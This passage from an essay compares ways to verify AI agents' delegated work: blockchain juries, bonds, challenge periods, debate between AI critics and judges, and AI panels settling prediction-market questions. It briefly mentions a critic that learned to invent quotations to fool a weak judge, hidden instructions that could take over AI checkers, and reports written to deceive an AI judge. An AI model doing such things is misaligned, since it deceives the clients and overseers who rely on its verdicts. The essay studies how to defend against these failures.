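| Who must know the truth | Most jurors on the last panel | One willing challenger, then the voters | One side with money, then the arbitrator | The critic, while the judge has to follow the argument |
| Why they would report it | They earn a fee for matching the majority | The challenger wins part of a bond | The winner takes the loser's bonds | The critic earns more by winning, but the judge may have no reason |
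| Who decides last | The largest panel, or token holders in a fork | Token holders | The arbitrator, or token holders in a fork | The judge |
| Ordinary job | No cost if nobody complains | A 500-dollar bond for two hours or longer | A 10-dollar bond for perhaps a day | An AI critic and judge for every job, within minutes |
| Disputed job | 15 to 156 dollars and about four days, more with appeals | The loser forfeits 500 dollars after two to four days | Bonds double each round, plus about 156 dollars for a careful jury | No second stage unless someone adds one |
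| Likeliest failure | Jurors agree on the obvious answer | Nobody checks | The arbitrator is wrong | The judge is misled or bribed |
| Suitable tasks | Disputes an outsider can judge from a short file | Public facts that are cheap to check | Yes-or-no questions with a reliable arbitrator | Long or technical work with flaws a critic can point to |

Juries, challenge periods and bonds seem cheap on an ordinary job mainly because nobody has to examine the work. With scalable oversight, the client pays for a critic and a judge on every job, but the report always gets read.

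The methods also serve different purposes, which makes them easy to combine. A challenge period or a bond game determines when somebody has to rule, a jury makes the ruling, and a debate helps whoever rules understand the case. UMA already puts a challenge period before a token vote, and Reality.eth can pass a disputed answer to Kleros.

### Honest judges and competent ones

Designers of blockchain courts and oracles mostly assume that a judge who wants the right answer can find it, and they try to guard against bribery, laziness and concentrated voting power. Researchers in scalable oversight mostly assume that the judge wants the right answer, and they try to help the judge find it.

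A client needs both. Suppose a provider of bad work can bribe the evaluator with probability *b*, and an evaluator it can't bribe approves the work by mistake with probability *m*. The false acceptance rate is then

*b* + (1 − *b*) × *m*.

If bribery and mistakes each have a 30 percent chance of making the evaluator approve bad work, it approves 51 percent of bad work. Eliminating either one lowers this to 30 percent. Halving both lowers it to about 28 percent, so partial progress on both problems can help more than solving one completely.

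There are exceptions to this division of labour. Kleros has specialised courts, and Accord can restrict juries to people with a professional credential. Both select for competence but don't help the jurors they select. Higher fees pay for more effort, but in Caragiannis and Schwartzbach's simulations more effort made misinformed jurors worse. A challenge period has the advantage that a single expert can dispute a problem nobody else noticed, but the expert then has to convince voters who may know much less.

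Debate's inventors designed the debaters' rewards to discourage lying, but those rewards do not change the judge's motives.

Honesty also depends on competence, because the incentive to tell the truth disappears if the people handing out the rewards can't recognise it. A juror who finds the flaw in the sales report profits from saying so only if enough other jurors will see it too. When Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against a weak judge, the critic learned to invent quotations because the judge couldn't tell they were fake.

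### The workflow from Google DeepMind

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined several of these methods in *Intelligent AI Delegation* in February 2026. They recommend the following procedure for work that is subjective or hard to verify:

1. Before starting, the provider puts a stake into the escrow contract.
2. After delivery, the contract treats the job as successful unless the client challenges it within an agreed period. To do so, the client must post a bond that matches the stake.
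3. If a program can't resolve the challenge, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides.
4. The contract follows the panel's ruling and either releases the money or takes the stake.
5. If somebody finds an error after the period ends, the provider's reputation score falls, although it no longer owes anything.

They also cover subcontracting. If the provider hires another agent to clean the database, it has to check that agent's work and give the client a signed record of the check. The provider stays liable to the client for the whole job, and can try to recover its losses from the subcontractor.

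This is a sensible outline, but Tomašev and colleagues didn't test it, and it inherits weaknesses from each part. Only the client can challenge a report, so a bad one stands if the client can't tell it's bad. The penalty for problems discovered late works only if the provider can't start again under a new name, and doing so costs almost nothing on ERC-8004.

A cheating provider could also use the matching bond to deter challenges by posting a large stake. Suppose a client is 80 percent sure of winning, and a win returns only its 1,000 dollars and its own bond. Challenging then earns 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × *B* on average, where *B* is the bond, so the client should expect to lose money if the provider stakes more than 4,000 dollars. The contract could prevent this by fixing the size of the stake or giving the winner the loser's bond, but Tomašev and colleagues specify neither.

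The panel is the least developed part. The paper doesn't specify how to choose the panel, how to pay it or what happens if somebody bribes it. If the members are AI agents, two threats listed in the paper also apply. A provider could hide instructions in its work that take over the AI systems checking it, and if the market relies on a few models, they could all fail together.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that poorer clients won't be able to afford thorough checking and will be left with work that nobody has verified. They suggest making checks compulsory for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

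### Can AI models settle oracle questions?

Two papers from the spring of 2026 tested how a panel of AI agents might perform, using questions from prediction markets.

Kota used questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange whose staff decide the answers. A search engine collected up to ten sources for each question, and three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta answered yes or no from the same sources. Each model was right 81 to 82 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by their confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, even a simple majority vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. But when DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

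All three models are much weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, so the accuracy figures probably understate what an AI panel can do now. The differences in accuracy between subjects may persist even as models improve. The weighted vote was right on 93 percent of sports questions but only 58 percent of questions about companies. Kota describes an earlier test by Chainlink Labs in which a single model was right on 99.7 percent of sports questions and 84.3 percent of political ones.

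Missing evidence caused some of the errors. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten sources mentioned him hosting, so all three models wrongly answered no. An AI judge could make the same mistake with the sales report if it treated a missing record as proof that nothing happened.

The models' answers can partly indicate when to distrust them. Kota grouped the questions by whether the models agreed and by their average confidence.

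| | Questions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Kota therefore proposes letting the models settle the 563 high-confidence questions and sending the other 626 to people. The models would have got 12 of the 563 wrong, so if people answered the rest perfectly, 99 percent of all the answers would be right. However, Kota chose the confidence cutoff using these same questions, so the rule still needs testing on new ones.

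In a second version, the models read one another's reasoning and could change their answers. Accuracy fell to 76 percent. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken models talked the others out of correct answers, but the figures don't support this very well. The models changed 45 answers for the worse and 43 for the better, a net loss of two, which can't explain a drop of about 80 correct answers. When all three agreed before any discussion, they were right 80 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent in the first version. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something other than the discussion.

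UMA's own AI checker can abstain by answering that it is too early to tell. Kota puts its accuracy at about 90 percent in one place and about 78 percent in another. The difference matters to anyone who uses such a model to choose which jobs to check. In the earlier calculation, a stranger who checked only flagged jobs would break even if 2.7 percent of jobs were bad and the model was 90 percent accurate. At 78 percent accuracy, 6.6 percent of jobs would have to be bad.

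### Ninety percent agreement with what?

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five models with web search to settle 259 Polymarket questions, all of which had been disputed at least once and had a final answer. They asked each model three times and took the majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final answer on 89.6 percent of the questions, Qwen Max on 89.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88 percent. The weakest model matched it on 71 percent.

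These figures are higher than Kota's, even though disputed questions ought to be harder. There are several possible reasons:

- As Liu and colleagues found, many disputes are about answers proposed too early, not about hard questions.
- A first dispute on Polymarket only starts a new round, so some of the 259 questions may never have gone to a vote.
- The researchers told the models to use only information from before the decision. They relied on this instruction, so a model could still have come across the result.

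A more basic problem is that UMA's decisions are not always a reliable answer key. A model that correctly answered "no" in the Ukraine minerals dispute would be marked wrong, and matching the vote on the ambiguous question about Zelensky's suit is little evidence that a model is accurate.

If a model agrees with the votes on 90 percent of yes-or-no questions, its accuracy still depends on how often the votes are right and on whether the model makes the same mistakes as the voters.

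| Votes that are right | Model's accuracy if it repeats all the voters' mistakes | Model's accuracy if it corrects as many of their mistakes as it can |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 95% |
| 80% | 70% | 90% |

If the votes are right 80 percent of the time, the agreement rate doesn't show whether the model is much better or worse than the voters. A developer who chose or trained a model for its agreement with past votes could also end up with one that is good at predicting how large token holders vote. Kota's answer key has a milder form of this problem because it consists of decisions by Kalshi's staff.

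Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict from a question's wording whether somebody would later dispute it. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A client probably couldn't rely on these models to tell whether its order was clear enough to avoid a dispute.

### Predicting a judge who rarely rules

A better answer key would come from someone both sides trust, such as an experienced analyst who studies the whole job. Paying that analyst to review every job would be too expensive, so the analyst could review only a random sample. Cheaper judges would predict the analyst's verdict on every job, and the system would pay them for their accuracy on the sampled ones.

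*Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano, 2016) proposed something similar for online discussions. A trusted moderator judges a small number of comments, and a machine learning model learns to predict how the moderator would judge the rest, partly from readers' votes.

In November 2024, Buterin suggested using markets for the predictions. He calls the broader approach "info finance". Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him describing it as starting from a fact you want to know and designing a market to elicit it. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* explains the version he called distilled human judgement. People bet on what a slow, trusted process would conclude, and somebody occasionally runs the process to settle the bets. Small markets normally attract few skilled traders, but Buterin expected that AI traders could produce fairly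 good information even from a market with 10 dollars of trading, according to Coinlive's repost of his essay, *From prediction markets to info finance*.

A judge who predicts a careful analyst's verdict gains by finding an unusual flaw, because the analyst would probably find it too, but a juror who finds the same flaw loses money if the other jurors miss it. Using such judges also removes the need to write test cases with secret answers, since any job could turn out to be a test.

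The payments have to be fairly large, though. Let *s* be the share of jobs the analyst reviews, *D* the difference between what a cheap judge earns for a right and a wrong prediction on a reviewed job, *g* the accuracy gained by careful work, and *c* the cost of that work. Careful work pays if

*s* × *D* × *g* > *c*.

Suppose an AI judge can spend $2 on a job to raise its accuracy from 70 to 90 percent, and the analyst reviews one job in 20. Then *D* must exceed $2 / (0.05 × 0.2), or $200.

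Even that gives little protection against bribery. A judge that lies about one job loses 0.05 × 200 = 10 dollars on average, so a provider could buy three votes out of five for a little over 30 dollars. So the client also needs a way to send a particular job to the analyst. Cheap judges will also copy the analyst's weaknesses. If the analyst never reads appendices, the judges have no reason to read them either.

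#### Sixteen films

Kleros tried a market of this kind in March 2026. Traders predicted how its technical chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films, on a scale where 65 means he liked the film more than 65 percent of those he had rated. He would watch only five: the three with the highest predictions, one picked at random and one he chose himself. Bets on the other 11 neither won nor lost. The system used Reality.eth's doubling bonds to enter his ratings, with a Kleros jury available for disputes.

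The technology worked, but the predictions were poor. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* reports that 113 people took part and that the market was off by 32 points on average. The market did better than the average opinion on a film-rating site (38) and ChatGPT without Clément's rating history (42). ChatGPT with that history did best, at 19. But guessing 50 for every film would have been off by only 22.

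Kleros points out that Lesaege tends to watch and rate films he expects to like, so a film could be quite good and still rank low among them. The choice of films probably also made the market look less accurate, because the three highest predictions out of 16 are likely to include some that are too high. On the one film chosen at random, the market was wrong by 17 points. For paid work, the system should draw the sample at random and only after the predictions are in.

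#### Which software matters most?

A larger trial, Deep Funding, divides grants among open-source software projects. In late 2025, experts made about 700 comparisons between 45 projects, and traders bet more than $10,000 on what the experts would say. Of the ten traders the organisers had subsidised, five made a profit and three made a small loss, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, a status report on the forum of the grant programme Gitcoin. The organisers put up about $44,000 so that people could trade, got back about $38,000, and count the $6,000 difference as the price of the information. The profits suggest that some traders predicted the experts' judgements fairly well, but they don't show whether those judgements were right.

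Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes the app for collecting the experts' opinions, reports that pairs of experts disagreed 40 percent of the time about which project was more valuable. If there is a right answer, two judges who err independently and are each right with probability *p* disagree with probability 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), so a 40 percent disagreement rate means each is right about 72 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement may have been about values, where neither side is wrong.

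Experts were also hard to recruit. After a public launch that Buterin promoted, only about 20 people completed the process. Niemerg made the task easier by showing experts an AI model's recommendation beside each comparison. That may improve their answers, but it also makes the answers less independent. A trader could do well by predicting the AI's recommendation, even when that recommendation was wrong.

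### One combined design for the sales report

Methods that work separately can fail when combined. Sun and colleagues tested this in 840 simulated runs of agent workflows. Sometimes a check produced a valid result but the payment contract did not use it. In other cases the only evaluator did not respond, so nobody could accept good work. Even after four repairs, the researchers could prove that the job maintained only 16 of the 68 required guarantees throughout. Of the rest, 12 failed and 40 remained unproven.

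Here is one way to combine the methods for the example job. The provider posts a 500-dollar bond, and the costs are assumptions.

| Stage | What it covers | Who does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Duplicates, totals and missing fields in the database | A program that both sides agreed on | 1 dollar per job |
| Critique | Whether the report follows from the database | An AI critic and an AI judge that use different models | 4 dollars per job |
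| Challenge | Anything the client objects to | The client, within three days and with a 500-dollar bond | Nothing unless the client uses it |
| Review | The whole job | An analyst drawn at random from a list both sides accepted | 200 dollars per review |

The AI judge can accept the report, reject it or mark the case as uncertain. The analyst reviews uncertain cases, acceptances that the client challenges, rejections that the provider appeals, and a random 5 percent of the remaining acceptances. The analyst does not know why any case was sent and earns the same fee whatever the ruling, which is final. The escrow contract must read that ruling, and the job must not expire before the analyst has time to give it.

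Suppose the database passes its tests, so the outcome depends only on the report. Assume the analyst is wrong one time in ten, providers appeal every rejection, and the client never challenges a good report but notices half of the worthless ones that the AI judge accepts.

| Out of 100 reports | Good reports | Worthless reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepts | 75 | 20 |
| AI judge is unsure | 15 | 20 |
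| AI judge rejects | 10 | 60 |
| Analyst reviews | 29 | 91 |
| Provider gets paid in the end | 97 | 19 |

If the AI judge decided alone and the contract paid only for clear acceptances, an honest provider would earn 150 dollars on average and a provider of worthless reports would earn 200. Under the combined design, with the bond included, the honest provider earns about 357 dollars and the provider of worthless reports loses about 222.

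Checking a good report costs 62.50 dollars on average, about 6 percent of the price. Sending every report to the analyst would cost 200 dollars each and be hardly more accurate, with error rates that add up to 20 percent instead of 21. The saving comes from the reports that the AI judge accepts and the analyst never sees, and most of the successful fraud would be among them.

#### What would still get through

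A provider could write its report to fool the AI judge and the client. If this always worked, only the random reviews could catch the provider, which would be paid 95.5 percent of the time and earn about 932 dollars per job. Raising the bond wouldn't solve this. Because the analyst sometimes makes mistakes, an honest provider would lose its bond in 2.9 percent of jobs, compared with 4.5 percent for the cheat, so the bond would have to be about 36,000 dollars before honesty paid better.

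The random reviews are more useful for measuring this fraud than for deterring it. If a platform's AI judge accepts 1,000 reports and 100 of them are bad in this way, a 5 percent sample should include about five of the bad ones, and the analyst should catch four or five of those. The platform would then know that its AI judge had a serious weakness, which it couldn't have learned from a low dispute rate, and could replace the judge.

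The analyst could also take a bribe. Choosing the analyst at random after delivery makes bribery harder, but a patient provider could approach everyone on a short list of specialists beforehand. A report that wrongly lists the price rise as the cause may also pass every stage if the real cause isn't in the database.

Other frauds don't involve bad work. Tomašev and colleagues list providers that steal a client's data, or hide a weakness in the finished product to exploit later. The provider in the example job could deliver a clean database and an excellent report, collect its 1,000 dollars, and sell a copy of the customer list. Its work would still pass an acceptance check. To prevent this, the client has to set limits before the work begins on what the agent can access and copy, for example by making it work inside a sealed system that the client controls.
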